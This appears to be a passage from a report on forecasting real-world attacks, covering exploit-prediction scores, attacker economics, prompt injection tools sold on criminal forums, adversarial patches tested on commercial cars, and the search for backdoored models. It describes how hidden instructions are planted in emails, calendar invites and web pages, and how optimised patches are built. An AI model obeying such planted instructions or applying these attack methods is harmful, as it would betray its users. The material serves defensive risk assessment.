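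Some disagreement between the systems is expected, because CVSS measures how much damage a flaw could do, while SSVC, another of the four, recommends how urgently to act. The 50% cut-off is also a poor test of a probability. If 1,000 flaws each score 5% and attackers exploit 50 of them, the forecast was exactly right, even though none of the 50 reached the cut-off. Many of the EPSS scores that Koscinski and colleagues examined also came from its two weaker early versions. Still, the study shows that EPSS seldom gives a flaw a high score before it reaches CISA's list. A company that patched only flaws scoring above 50% would have missed most of the flaws that ended up on the list.

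Koscinski and colleagues found that CVSS gave these flaws high scores more consistently than EPSS did. Risk Based Prioritization's *EPSS and CISA KEV*, a practitioners' guide, concludes that EPSS ranks them better. Both can be true, because CVSS gives high scores to about half of all flaws, including most of the dangerous ones. *Vulnerability Management Chaining* (Shimizu and Hashimoto, 2025) combines the systems. It keeps flaws that are on CISA's list or score at least 8.8% on EPSS, then drops those with a CVSS score below 7. On 28,377 flaws, this method kept 85.6% of the exploited ones and cut the urgent work by about 95%.

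Users are often surprised that a flaw under active attack can have a low EPSS score. FIRST deliberately leaves recent sensor records out of the daily inputs because it found that including them made the model rate every flaw without a recorded attack as safe, although the sensors miss many attacks. Publishing scores based on those records would also give away data that FIRST's partners sell. FIRST advises that evidence of exploitation should override the score. Mell and Spring propose a related correction. They use a flaw's past EPSS scores to estimate the chance that attackers have already exploited it, then take the higher of that estimate and the current score. If the flaw is on a KEV list, they set the figure to 100%. No public data shows how accurate the estimate is.

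### From one flaw to a whole class

A defender may care less about any single flaw than about a group, such as every flaw in one product. If pᵢ is the probability that attackers exploit flaw i, the chance that they exploit at least one is

P = 1 − ∏(1 − pᵢ)

The symbol ∏ means that the terms are multiplied together. Each term is the chance that one flaw is not exploited, so the product is the chance that none are. For one hundred flaws at 1% each, the chance that at least one is exploited is P = 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. The expected number of exploited flaws is one, but some months will have two or three and others none.

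Mell, Bojanova and Galhardo (2024), in *Measuring the Exploitation of Weaknesses in the Wild*, applied this formula to EPSS scores for 130 types of software weakness every week for almost three years. Only ten types stayed at 100% throughout. Types with more known flaws did not always have a higher risk. One type with 19 known flaws averaged 51%, while another with 97 averaged 41%.

Small errors in individual scores can add up to a large error for a class. On the day version 5 came out, one flaw's score rose from 0.04% to 0.71%, according to cvelogic's *CVE-2026-5213*. If all the scores in a class of one hundred flaws rose this much, the estimated probability that at least one would be exploited would jump from 4% to 51% without any attacker doing anything new.

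Multiplying the terms is correct only if the flaws are independent, meaning that the exploitation of one does not change the chance that another is exploited. Often they are not independent. Suppose each of one hundred flaws has a 1% chance of being exploited in a given month. If all of them depend on the same trick, attackers may exploit all of them or none, and the chance that at least one is exploited is only 1%. If an attacker instead needs exactly one way in each month and picks it at random from the hundred, that chance is 100%.

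Most real cases lie somewhere between. Suppose that in one month out of ten a criminal group takes an interest in the product, and each flaw then has a 9.1% chance of exploitation. In the other nine months the chance is 0.1%. The average is still 1%:

0.1 × 9.1% + 0.9 × 0.1% = 1%

At least one flaw is almost certain to be exploited in a month when the group is interested, compared with a 9.5% chance in a quiet month. The overall chance is about 19%, far below the 63% that independence would imply. The expected number of exploited flaws is still one a month, but most are exploited in the months when the group is interested, about nine at a time. A forecaster who assumes independence will overestimate how often exploitation occurs and underestimate how many flaws are exploited in the worst months.

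### What carries over to attacks on AI

EPSS already covers ordinary flaws in AI software, such as those in Langflow. A forecaster can use some of its inputs for attacks on a model's behaviour, but their meaning changes.

Published prompts and attack programs are the AI counterpart of public exploit code. In the 2019 data, attackers exploited 16.5% of the flaws with published proof-of-concept code and 37.1% of those with an exploit in a ready-made tool. Most published attacks on AI come with a demonstration, so having one does little to predict which attacks criminals will use. It probably helps more to know whether someone has packaged the attack for people who couldn't have devised it.

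Wide deployment is also a useful predictor for AI systems. EPSS uses the vendor's name partly as a proxy for how many people run the software, and an AI product's user numbers could serve the same purpose. Age is harder to apply. Jacobs and colleagues expected old software flaws to attract less interest because fewer machines still have them, but an AI attack technique with no complete fix may gain targets as it ages, as more companies deploy vulnerable systems.

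The lack of CVE numbers is a more basic obstacle, because EPSS scores only flaws in the official CVE list. That list has gaps even for ordinary software. Empirical Security counted at least 1,983 CVE numbers in public use on 5 October 2026 that had no entry in it. A CVE entry also normally ties a flaw to particular versions of a product, but a company can change a hosted AI model without giving users a new version number, so it may be unclear whether last month's attack still works. Attacks are also harder to detect, because an attacker can keep rewording a prompt injection, and a rule that looks for fixed text will miss the new wording.

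Finally, a software exploit often works every time on a vulnerable machine, while an attack on a model may work once in a hundred tries. The formula for a class can be reused here, with attempts in place of flaws. If a malicious email has a 1% chance of fooling each assistant that reads it, and 200 assistants read it, the chance of at least one success is 1 − 0.99²⁰⁰, or about 87%. But if all 200 run the same model behind the same filter, they may nearly all resist or nearly all fail, and the chance of at least one success could be much closer to 1%. A forecast therefore needs separate estimates of whether anyone will try and whether an attempt will work. EPSS estimates only the first, based on data from thousands of exploited flaws. Nobody has a comparable record for attacks on models' behaviour, so a forecaster has to set the weights by judgement, starting with what attackers stand to gain.

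## What an attack must earn before anyone uses it

A criminal who wants money will use an attack only if it promises more than anything else they could do with the same time and skill. As a decision rule:

p × G × N − F − c × N − J > A

- p is the success rate, the share of attempts that end with the attacker getting something of value. An agent that obeys a hidden instruction doesn't count if a filter then blocks the payment.
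- G is the gain per success, meaning what the attacker keeps after paying any helpers.
- N is the number of targets.
- F is the fixed cost of building or buying the attack, which is the same for one target or a million.
- c is the cost per target, such as sending a message or researching a victim.
- J is the expected punishment, the chance of arrest multiplied by what an arrest would cost the attacker.
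- A is the profit from the attacker's best alternative, which is often ordinary phishing.

An attack that nobody uses may need only a small improvement to become a criminal's best option. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an attack costs $1,000 to build and five cents per target, and that it earns $300 from one in 1,000 of its 10,000 targets. It brings in $3,000 and costs $1,500. A 1% chance of a penalty worth $50,000 takes off another $500, which leaves an expected profit of $1,000. A criminal who could make $1,200 from phishing in the same time would choose phishing. But if the attack's success rate rose from 0.10% to 0.11%, its expected profit would rise to $1,300, and it would become the better choice.

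Nobody has good figures for most of these quantities. Allodi (2018), who infiltrated a Russian cybercrime market to study its economics, wrote that the factors behind attackers' decisions remained unclear and unquantified.

### Finding victims and getting paid

Herley (2016) uses a simpler rule in *Security, Cyber-crime and Scale*: an attack's average gain, counting failed attempts, must exceed its cost. Herley argues that security research concentrates on breaking in and neglects the thief's need to choose victims and turn access into money.

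Choosing victims is hard when few people are worth attacking. Suppose one person in 10,000 is a worthwhile victim, and the attacker has to succeed once in every 20 attempts to cover costs. The attacker then needs some visible clue that is 500 times more common among worthwhile victims than among everyone else:

(1/20) ÷ (1/10,000) = 500

For comparison, Herley cites mammogram figures in which a positive result is only about 14.5 times more common in women with cancer than in women without it.

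An attacker can skip this step if reaching everyone takes little effort, as with spam or with text hidden on a busy web page that AI agents already visit. Attacks that require physical presence still need it, because getting close to a million people takes far more work than getting close to one. This makes printed patches less useful to criminals.

Turning stolen access into money is hard. Banks can reverse most transfers, so a thief with a stolen password also needs a money mule, who receives the transfer and forwards the money in a form that nobody can reverse. Each mule can be used only once or twice. Access to a thousand infected computers in rich countries sold for only about $100 to $180. An AI agent that can pay in cryptocurrency would make theft easier, because no bank can reverse the payment.

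### Why so many weaknesses go unexploited

In *Where Do All the Attacks Go?* (2011), Florêncio and Herley ask why everyone isn't hacked every day. One survey they cite found that 20% of people had used a pet's name or a significant date as a password, yet estimates suggest that fewer than 5% of users lose an account to hijackers each year.

Florêncio and Herley argue that a thief who will take anyone's money picks one method and tries it on a crowd, so the profit depends on how well the whole crowd resists it. People with terrible passwords can escape because too few others make the same mistake for the attack to be profitable. Security specialists often say that a system is only as secure as its weakest link, and Florêncio and Herley accept this for an attacker who is after one particular person and can look for that person's weakness.

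Their main example is guessing the name of somebody's dog. Suppose 1% of people use it as their bank password, a program can find the dog's name online for 1% of people, and it can find the bank username for 1%. If these are independent, the attack opens one account per million people:

0.01 × 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.000001

If 100 criminals have the same idea, they all get into the same account. If that account holds $100, each criminal makes an average of $1 from researching a million people.

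Whether attackers use an attack also depends on their alternatives. Researchers found a way to make a card terminal accept a stolen European bank card without the right PIN. Florêncio and Herley saw little reason for thieves to use it, because European shops also accepted American cards, which didn't need a PIN.

The percentages in the dog example are assumptions. Bad passwords lead to little harm, but this is only indirect evidence for the theory, and banks' fraud checks may explain much of it, as the paper acknowledges. The paper also treats the risk of arrest as negligible. Still, the central point about averages is hard to dispute, and it explains how an attack can work perfectly on some people and never be worth trying.

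By this reasoning, AI systems are less safe than the web users of 2011 for two reasons. Florêncio and Herley observe that users can all be careless as long as they are careless in different ways, but many AI products run on the same few models, so one attack may work on many of them. Labour is also cheaper. Florêncio and Herley thought it impractical for a thief to read through a thousand stolen Facebook accounts for hints about bank usernames, but a language model can now do that for very little money. Carlini and colleagues made a similar point in 2025 with a formula that lucavauda, in *Failure got cheap*, summarises as profit per exploit times the number of victims, minus the cost of finding and exploiting the flaw. If AI cuts that cost, programs with few users become worth attacking.

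### Why attackers keep old exploits

Attackers are also slow to replace an exploit that still works. Allodi, Massacci and Williams (2021), in *The Work‐Averse Cyberattacker Model*, assume that a new exploit costs a lot to develop, while an old one costs almost nothing to keep running. Income from the old exploit shrinks as people patch their machines. The attacker switches when the extra income from a new exploit justifies its cost, after a delay of

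T = (1/δ) × ln[C/r − (δ/(λ + δ)) × M]

C is the cost of the new exploit, r is the income per machine, and M is the number of extra machines the exploit would reach. The patching rate is λ, and δ is the attacker's discount rate, or how strongly they prefer money now to money later. The formula applies when the bracket is at least 1. The wait is longer when the new exploit costs more and shorter when it would reach more extra machines.

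The formula is better at predicting whether a change lengthens or shortens the delay than at predicting dates, because nobody knows criminals' discount rates (δ). If the bracketed term equals 1,000, the delay is about 2.3 years when δ is 3 per year and about 35 years when δ is 0.2 per year.

The model was tested on records from Symantec's security software, which covered more than a million computers for up to three years. The records yielded about 2.3 million observations of pairs of successive attacks. Among pairs 1,000 days apart, about 20% still used the same exploit. The second attack became more likely to target a new flaw than the old one only after about 800 days. An earlier version of the work, *The Work-Averse Attacker Model* (Allodi and Massacci, 2015), likewise found that an exploit lasts about two years before attackers replace it.

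The model also predicts that attackers will rarely develop two exploits for the same version of a program, since the second would reach no new machines. The data mostly fit this prediction. The one clear exception was a pair of flaws in Internet Explorer 7. The second exploit was little more than the first with its code rearranged, so it took almost no work to write.

This is good evidence that mass attackers change tools slowly, but weaker evidence about why. The records don't identify attackers, so nobody could follow one attacker's choices over time. Allodi and colleagues concede that a shortage of skilled exploit writers, or difficulty buying the necessary parts, could produce a similar pattern. The data is also old, since they extracted it in 2013.

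Under the model, a crude attack on AI may keep a sophisticated one out of use. If misspelling a company's name gets a phishing page past a detector, an optimised image that fools the same detector brings in no new victims. The model fits hosted AI products less well, because the provider can change the AI system for every customer overnight, and an attacker's income may then stop at once instead of shrinking over months. Allodi and colleagues expect attackers to behave differently if keeping an exploit working becomes a significant cost.

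### Attackers who don't want money

Florêncio and Herley deliberately exclude attackers motivated by curiosity, revenge or fame, and well-resourced groups, often working for states, that target specific victims. Allodi and colleagues also model only mass attackers, but the "revenue" in their model can be status on a hacker forum.

A spy agency may want the files of a single ministry and value them far above any market price, so it can justify an attack too expensive for a thief to profit from. It will also look for that ministry's weakest point, so the ministry is no longer protected by being one of many possible targets.

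Attacks by pranksters, activists and researchers can be just as hard to predict from profits. In 2016, Twitter users taught Microsoft's Tay chatbot to produce racist tweets without needing to earn anything from it. Herley describes attackers who spent several hours taking over journalist Matt Honan's accounts and wiping his devices, without causing him any direct financial loss. For an activist, one embarrassing success against a well-known company may be enough. Researchers earn publications and bug bounties, so they will break products that no thief would profit from attacking.

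A forecaster should therefore estimate the chance of an attack separately for each group. Suppose, for example, that the chance of use within a year is 10% for thieves, 5% for states and 4% for pranksters. If the groups act independently, the chance that at least one of them uses the attack is

1 − (0.90 × 0.95 × 0.96) ≈ 18%

A forecast based on profit alone would have given 10%.

### How attackers get past machine-learning defences

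Many published attacks on AI compute a gradient, which shows how a model's output shifts with each small change to its input. *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* (Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues, 2022), written by researchers from universities and industry, argues that criminals mostly manage without one. The paper includes the study of phishing pages that NIST's taxonomy cites.

Besides cropping and blurring images, attackers changed the style of the company's name on 25 of the 100 altered pages and left the name out on 16. Some pages combined several tricks, and none of the tricks required knowledge of the model.

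The authors say they can't be certain that nobody used a gradient. Their sample also contains only pages that left the detector unsure. A really good adversarial example would have made the detector confident that the page was harmless, so nobody would have sent it for review. The study shows that simple tricks cause trouble for a commercial detector, but it is much weaker evidence that sophisticated ones are rare.

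A second case, from Facebook, shows why an attack that works on a model may fail against a product. A spammer there has to get past four layers of defence, which check for automated behaviour, fake or stolen accounts, suspicious activity and, finally, forbidden content. Academic attacks usually target the kind of model found in the last layer. Many of them query a model thousands of times, which is the sort of automation the first layer is meant to stop. Spammers who get blocked usually can't tell which layer blocked them.

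The third case concerns the cost of an attack, which researchers often measure in queries. In a 2021 contest, teams altered ten phishing pages to get them past seven detectors without changing how the pages looked. Four teams succeeded completely, using 320, 343, 608 and 9,982 queries. By that measure, the first team's attack had the lowest cost, but that team had two people and finished on day 42, while the team with 608 queries was one person who finished on day 12. The team with almost 10,000 queries had probably automated the work and spent little human effort. Days are an imperfect measure too, since the winners waited to see how their rivals did. In the decision rule, F and c should include a criminal's time and expertise, which query counts don't measure.

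Apruzzese and colleagues also reviewed 88 papers on attacks and defences from four leading security conferences between 2019 and 2021. Only 20% included experiments on real machine-learning systems, and 27% had no mention of economics. Such papers usually give a forecaster the value of p under favourable conditions, but little information about the other quantities.

### What practitioners think, and what they could know

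Several surveys summarised by Apruzzese and colleagues suggest that the people who build AI systems don't worry much about these attacks. In 2020, Kumar and colleagues asked 28 companies about attacks on machine learning, and most didn't know how to answer. In 2021, Boenisch and colleagues found many developers who said they had never thought about securing their models. Bieringer and colleagues reported in 2022 that a third of the developers they interviewed felt insecure about such attacks, although most lacked the understanding to defend against them.

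These answers are poor evidence about attackers. A developer who has never thought about an attack is unlikely to be looking for one.

Raff, Benaroch and Farris argue in *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* that attacks on models are unlikely in most businesses because attackers usually have an easier option. Someone who wants to falsify a cancer diagnosis can alter the medical record instead of calculating changes to the scan, and malware authors can disguise a program with widely available packing tools.

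They also calculate when it is worth paying for a robust model, one that resists adversarial inputs but usually makes more ordinary mistakes. If all errors cost the same and training costs nothing extra, the accuracy a company gives up should be no more than its current accuracy times the share of inputs that are attacks. For a model that is 95% accurate and faces attacks on 1% of inputs, the limit is

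0.95 × 0.01 = 0.95 percentage points

The robust version must then be at least 94.05% accurate. When attacks are rarer, the company can afford to lose even less.

The calculation is sound on its assumptions, but it can't show that attacks are rare, because the user supplies the attack rate. Raff and colleagues set the rate for each type of attack largely by their own judgement. They rate poisoning as close to zero and consider evasion realistic when the attacker has limited knowledge of the model. They recommend robust models for some cases, such as antivirus software that attackers can buy and take apart. Some of their cheaper defences, such as requiring a credit card before anyone can query a model, are hard to apply to agents like email assistants, which have to read messages from strangers.

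The main objection to this reassurance is that few systems may have been open to attack, or few victims may have noticed. Grosse and colleagues found that companies generally either let outsiders query a model and see its outputs or gave them no access. If most models are closed to outsiders, a low number of incidents is weak evidence that the open ones are safe.

Two invented cases show why the number of exposed systems matters. In the first, 50 of 1,000 systems are exposed, attackers hit 20% of those each year, and victims notice one attack in ten. In the second, all 1,000 are exposed, attackers hit 0.1% each year, and victims notice every attack. Both cases produce one known attack a year. But if all 1,000 systems in the first case become exposed, there will be 200 attacks a year, compared with one in the second. Companies are exposing more systems as they connect agents to email and the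 web, so a forecaster should divide known attacks by the number of exposed systems where possible.

### Prompt injection tools for $150 a month

Criminals have begun to offer prompt injection tools for sale. Tarre (2026) reported in *Proofpoint flags underground AI prompt injection tools* on 30 July that sellers on closed forums were advertising subscriptions from about $150 a month. Proofpoint's *Notes from Underground* lists four products, which generate emails, PDFs, calendar invitations and web pages containing hidden instructions. The calendar version is the most worrying because an invitation can appear in a victim's calendar before they accept it, and an assistant may then read it without the victim doing anything.

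Someone who advertises a tool has built it, or claims to have, and expects to find buyers. Advertisements help with forecasting because, in the data behind EPSS, a ready-made tool was a better sign of real use than a published demonstration. The price is also a rough estimate of F for a buyer, who now pays $150 a month instead of doing weeks of work.

It doesn't show that anyone has bought the tool, that it works, or that it has earned a buyer money. Proofpoint calls the techniques experimental and doubts that agents would process the hidden text in one of the PDFs. It had not seen criminals hide instructions in emails regularly or on a large scale. It speculates that criminals have too little reason to change while attacks on people still work so well, which would mean that A in the rule is too high.

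The low price is a weak sign that the tools don't earn much. Someone with a reliable way to steal thousands of dollars a month would have little reason to rent it out for $150. But a seller can rent the same software to many customers and leave the risk of arrest to them. Herley thinks people who sell infrastructure to other criminals probably capture much of the profit in cybercrime.

### How many visits would pay for the tool?

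Suppose a thief rents the web page generator for a month and makes $20 each time an agent falls for the trap. The number of agent visits needed to recover the rent is

visits = $150 ÷ (success rate × $20)

The table shows the result for three success rates. It also shows how the result changes if each visit costs five cents and, separately, if the thief would have earned $500 that month doing something else.

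| Success rate | Visits to recover $150 | With a cost of 5 cents per visit | To recover $150 and match $500 earned elsewhere |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 8% | 94 | 97 | 407 |
| 1% | 750 | 1,000 | 3,250 |
| 0.2% | 3,750 | Never | 16,250 |

The $20 is an assumption. The success rates come from tests of how often models complied with injected instructions, not from actual thefts. A model can comply without the thief getting paid, for example if the agent has no access to money or its owner has to approve each payment. If only one compliant agent in ten leads to a payment, the figures in the second column rise tenfold, and even at an 8% success rate the thief needs about 940 visits.

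At a 0.2% success rate, a visit earns the thief an average of four cents. If each visit costs five cents, the thief loses money no matter how many agents come, so a defence that lowers the success rate this far can make the attack unprofitable without blocking it completely. If visits are almost free, the same defence only raises the number of visits the thief needs. Whether 3,750 visits is a lot depends on how many agents with permission to spend money browse the web in a month.

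## Adversarial patches and backdoors: attacks seldom seen outside the laboratory

Researchers reported in 2017 that stickers on a road sign could fool a vision model, and Wired and Ars Technica soon reported that self-driving cars might be at risk. Attackers have since had about nine years to try this on real traffic. Backdoors have also been known for years. In February 2019 the Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), which funds research for US intelligence agencies, announced a programme to detect them. The known hostile uses mostly involve cruder methods, such as paint, old tyres or ordinary malware.

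### How researchers make a patch

A researcher starts with an arbitrary pattern, adds it to pictures of a sign and measures how confident a model is that the sign is there. With access to the model's internals, the researcher can calculate how to change each colour so that this confidence falls. They adjust the pattern slightly and repeat the process many times, on pictures that vary in size, angle and lighting. The goal is to find the pattern that minimises

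(average confidence across the simulated views) + λ × (penalty for colours a printer can't reproduce)

where λ sets how much the penalty counts.

A printed patch usually works less well than a simulated one. A distant sign fills few pixels, so the camera loses fine detail. Viewing the sign at an angle distorts the pattern, and sun or shade shifts its colours. *The Outline of Deception* (Ji, Hu and colleagues, 2025) explains that physical attacks therefore need larger changes than digital ones. Larger changes are easier for people to notice. A transfer attack may also fail because the substitute model and the target rely on different features of the sign.

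Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, measured how distance changes a patch's effect outdoors. They tested one printed patch on the same model they had used to design it. The patch hid a stop sign in 88.9% of video frames from within 5 metres, 3.1% of frames from 15 to 20 metres, and 74.5% of frames from 25 to 30 metres.

Much of the later research tries to fix one of these weaknesses. A 2019 design put a small pattern for close range inside a larger one for long range. Other researchers disguised patches as graffiti, or replaced them with shadows and projected light. Yuan, Li and colleagues (2024), in *ITPATCH*, object that ordinary patches are conspicuous and affect every passing car. They used fluorescent ink that is transparent until the attacker shines an ultraviolet lamp on it, so the attacker can target a particular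 car. In low light, the attack faked or changed a sign at least 98.31% of the time and hid one at least 87.81% of the time. But someone has to paint the sign and then bring a lamp close to it, and the best results depend on low light.

Ji and colleagues put their patch along the edge of the sign, where drivers are less likely to notice it, and report success rates of up to 90%. *T2I-Based Physical-World Appearance Attack against Traffic Sign Recognition Systems in Autonomous Driving*, another paper from late 2025, uses text-to-image generators for its attack.

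Such figures rarely come from tests of products. Evtimov, Cui and colleagues, in *Security and Machine Learning in the Real World*, observe that the vast majority of academic work on adversarial examples studies models in isolation. Wang and colleagues list six earlier papers on hiding or faking road signs with printed patches or posters. Only two included a test on a commercial car, and each used a single car model.

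### Thirty tests on four cars

Wang and colleagues ran a much larger test. They borrowed or rented four car models from 2023 and 2024, all from brands among the 15 best-selling in the US, and chose three attacks that, in earlier papers, had fooled AI models they weren't designed for. All three are meant to stop a car from detecting a sign. None had public code, so the team rebuilt them. Two of the rebuilt attacks came within about three percentage points of their published success rates on the models they were designed for, and the third exceeded its published rate.

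The team calculated each attack on two substitute models, YOLO v5 and Faster R-CNN. They attached the printed patches to stop signs and 25 mph speed limit signs on the roof of a car park. One car recognised only stop signs, two recognised only speed limits, and one, called C2, recognised both. That made five functions to attack:

3 attacks × 2 substitute models × 5 functions = 30 combinations

The team ran each combination three times. A run counted as a successful attack if the car failed to display the sign when the driver needed it. All the cars displayed the unaltered signs every time.

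| Attack | Success on unfamiliar models in the original paper | C2, stop signs | The other four functions |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| RP2 | 18.9% | 3 of 3 runs with Faster R-CNN, 0 of 3 with YOLO v5 | 0 of 24 runs |
| SIB | 46.1% | 3 of 3 runs with YOLO v5, 0 of 3 with Faster R-CNN | 0 of 24 runs |
| FTE | 89.8% | 0 of 6 runs | 0 of 24 runs |

Of the 30 combinations, 28 had no effect. The overall success rate was 6.67%, compared with an average of 51.6% in the original papers. But two patches defeated C2's stop sign recognition every time, so some laboratory attacks work on a car that people can buy. The published rates also did not predict which attacks would work, since FTE had the highest rate but never succeeded, and one of the two successful attacks was RP2, which had the lowest.

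Three runs are very few for judging any one combination, because a patch that works half the time will fail all three runs one time in eight. But the results across all 30 combinations are hard to explain by chance. If every run had a 51.6% chance of success, only three or four combinations should have failed all three runs.

Wang and colleagues estimate that their results apply to at least 33.2% of the sign recognition systems sold in the US in 2023. This estimate is too high because it counts every car sold by five brands, although the team tested only one model from each of four. A "success" also means only that an icon didn't appear on the dashboard, and a driver who is paying attention can still see the sign and stop. The danger is greater in cars that automatically brake or change speed in response to signs.

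### Cars that remember signs

Wang and colleagues suspect that one reason the attacks did so much worse on cars than on models is that the cars keep signs in memory. They showed a sign to a stationary car for one or three seconds, hid it for up to a minute, and then drove past the spot where it had been. Three of the four cars still responded as if the sign were there. Ordinary object tracking typically keeps an object in memory for less than three seconds.

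A car with this memory needs to recognise a sign only once on its way towards it. In a simplified model, the car has n separate chances to detect the sign, and the attack works with probability p each time, independently of the others. To hide a sign, the attack has to work every time. To fake one, it has to work only once:

P(sign stays hidden) = pⁿ

P(fake sign appears) = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If a detector makes ten independent attempts to see a sign, a patch that hides the sign 90% of the time will hide it on all ten attempts in only 35% of cases. A patch that fakes a sign has to work only once, so one that works 10% of the time will succeed in 65% of cases.

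Wang and colleagues use a more detailed version, because a patch works better at some distances than at others. They divide the approach into b bands of distance and measure fᵢ, the share of frames in band i in which the attack works. For hiding attacks,

system-level success = f₁ᵏ × f₂ᵏ × … × f_bᵏ, where k = d / (b × v × t)

Here d is the distance at which the car would normally detect the sign, v is the car's speed, and t is how long the car must see a sign to memorise it. The exponent k is the number of chances to memorise the sign within each band.

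In their results, RP2 succeeds much less often at the system level than in individual frames. On the model it was designed for, it worked in 41.8%, 10.0%, 23.8%, 65.4%, 99.9% and 100% of frames in six successive five-metre bands, starting with the one closest to the sign, for an average of 56.8%. At 25 mph, with a memory time of one second, k is about 0.45 and the system-level success rate is 10.5%. With a memory time of half a second, it is 1.1%. Nobody outside the manufacturers knows the true memory time, because the experiments showed only that one second was enough. Wang and colleagues averaged the system-level rate over three speeds and a range of memory times, and got 6.6%.

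The formula also assumes that the chances are independent, which is doubtful. If a patch exploits a weakness that the car's model has at every distance, it will tend to work at all of them. In the extreme case, where the attack works either at every moment or at none, a hiding attack with a 90% success rate keeps that rate however many chances the car has. The true figure for ten chances could therefore be anywhere between 35% and 90%. The car tests suggest strong dependence, since every combination worked either all three times or never. Success seems to have depended more on whether the patch suited the car's model than on luck at each moment.

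Memory can't explain the pattern of results either. C1, the one car without it, resisted all six patches the team tried on it. C2, the only car that any patch fooled, has memory. Wang and colleagues call memory a major factor but admit they don't know why C2's stop sign function was so weak.

The low speed of the tests may have made hiding a sign harder than it would be on a road. The team drove at 5 mph for safety, so a car needed about 13 seconds to cover the last 30 metres, compared with less than three seconds at 25 mph. If a car remembers a sign for one second after detecting it, and an attack has an independent 90% chance of hiding the sign in each second, the attack would succeed over the whole distance about 24% of the time at 5 mph and 75% of the time at 25 mph. The 6.67% figure is therefore not a reliable estimate of the success rate on real roads.

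It is an even worse guide to fake signs, because the team tried only hiding attacks on the cars. The team also calculated success rates for two attacks from the SIB paper, one that hides signs and one that fakes them. On the model they were designed for, the hiding attack appears about three times as effective when success is counted frame by frame. When the calculation includes memory, however, the faking attack succeeds 87.6% of the time and the hiding attack 45.1%. On unfamiliar models, the figures are 64.2% and 12.4%. If these calculations hold for real cars, an attacker would be more likely to succeed by putting up a fake stop sign than by hiding a real one.

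### Tyres, stripes and wigs

The clearest hostile uses of patterns against machine vision come from the war in Ukraine. In about August 2023, Russia began covering parked bombers with old tyres. Schuyler Moore, then chief technology officer of US Central Command, later cited this as an example of how to confuse computer vision. The War Zone's *Russia Covering Aircraft With Tires Is About Confusing Image-Matching Missile Seekers* treats that remark as confirmation of the tyres' purpose. Some missiles find their target by comparing sensor images with stored ones, and an aircraft covered in tyres no longer matches. For the same reason, Russia added shading to its warships in Crimea to break up their outlines.

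*Russian Trucks Get 'Dazzle' Paint To Throw Off AI-Enabled Drones* (Newdick, June 2026) describes Russian army trucks painted with white stripes or leaf-like swirls. The Royal Navy painted ships in a similar way from 1917 to make it harder for submarine crews to judge the ships' course and speed. The paint on the trucks seems meant to confuse Ukrainian drones that use AI to recognise vehicles.

The stripes work differently from an optimised patch. In the Radionavigation Laboratory's *Dazzle Camouflage Confuses AI Drones* (2026), Todd Humphreys of the University of Texas says that the stripes make the trucks unlike the classifier's training images. The painter needs no access to the model and does no calculations. None of the reports mentions anyone testing a pattern against a model, and Newdick calls the paint an improvised response.

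Nobody has shown publicly that the zebra camouflage on Russian trucks works. Infrared sensors may see through it, and RUSI's *Why Russian trucks in Ukraine are covered in ‘zebra’ camouflage* (2026) notes that much depends on how a drone combines ordinary and thermal cameras. In July, Radionavigation Laboratory's *Machine Vision Arms Race Continues in Ukraine* (2026) stated that people were still flying the battlefield drones remotely, and a person can easily see a striped truck. A Ukrainian drone commander quoted in Spooky's *Russia Uses WWI-Era Zebra Camouflage to Protect Its Vehicles* (2026) said the paint would not prevent strikes, but he would be unlikely to admit it if it did.

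Any benefit may also be brief. Humphreys expects each paint scheme to stop working once engineers retrain the classifier on thousands of pictures of painted vehicles. Newdick points out that the stripes could then become a liability, since nothing else on the battlefield looks like them. But an army can also change its paint, and Moore has warned that programmers could spend a great deal of time on countermeasures and gain little once the next pattern appears.

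Face recognition has a longer record of criminal attacks, but the methods are just as crude. People used masks and wigs against the identity-checking company ID.me, but these were disguises without optimised patterns. The table grades these cases on the five-stage scale, from research model (one) to repeated use for gain (five).

| Case | Method | Highest stage shown |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Fluorescent ink on road signs | Optimised pattern | One: works on research models |
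| Printed patches on road signs | Optimised pattern | Two: defeated one function of one commercial car |
| Tyres on bombers, shading on ships | Improvised camouflage | Three: used in war, effect unknown |
| Striped trucks | Improvised camouflage | Three: used in war, effect unknown |
| Masks and wigs against ID.me | Disguise | Four: part of a $2.5 million fraud |

Crude methods received all the highest grades, so the wording of a forecast matters a great deal. The forecast "Someone will use a visual pattern to mislead a hostile AI system" had come true by 2023, if attempts count. None of these cases would settle the much narrower forecast "Someone will use an optimised patch to mislead a hostile AI system".

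The military cases also suggest what prompts such attacks. Russia wanted to protect its trucks and aircraft from weapons that recognise their targets, not to steal anything, and it could try paint or tyres cheaply. The threat from those weapons was also growing when the stripes appeared, because Ukraine was stepping up an AI-assisted campaign against Russian supply vehicles. The Radionavigation Laboratory expects such tactics to become common as AI takes over more of the work from drone pilots.

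### Backdoors and infected model files

In IARPA's TrojAI programme, which began in 2020, teams competed to find backdoors that the organisers had planted in models. The programme's final report, *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, January 2026), also describes a search for real backdoors. Researchers ran TrojAI's detection methods on models from public repositories and found no coordinated attacks on widely deployed AI systems. The report adds that hidden triggers "are not currently being seen in the wild".

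The first of these findings doesn't rule out a single backdoored model aimed at one company, because such an attack would be neither coordinated nor widely deployed. The report also doesn't cover the months since January 2026, so a forecaster needs to check for newer cases before relying on it.

Criminals upload harmful models, but these carry ordinary malware, which runs on the victim's computer when they load the file. The model itself may work normally, and it has no hidden trigger. Forecasters should count these files with other malware, for which there are decades of data. The files provide little evidence about hidden triggers, except that people will download a model without checking it.

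Reese and colleagues mention other incidents that come closer to a backdoor. Spammers have tried to shift Gmail's filter gradually by influencing the examples it learns from, which is a real attack on training data, though again without a trigger. At ByteDance, the company behind TikTok, an intern allegedly sabotaged the training of a model, according to a Chinese news report cited by Reuters. An insider can tamper with a model without tricking anyone into downloading a file.

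Researchers have also shown how an outsider could plant a backdoor. In a demonstration called PoisonGPT, they offered a tampered language model under a name that users could mistake for a trusted one. Other researchers pointed out that some large training datasets are only lists of web addresses, so anyone can buy an expired domain on such a list and change what future developers download. The security company Wiz broke into AI hosting services run by SAP and Hugging Face and reached other customers' private models, which an attacker could have altered. These demonstrations show that the routes were open at the time, but not whether any attacker intended to use them.

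How much weight the empty search deserves depends on how good the detectors are. TrojAI's teams relied mainly on two methods:

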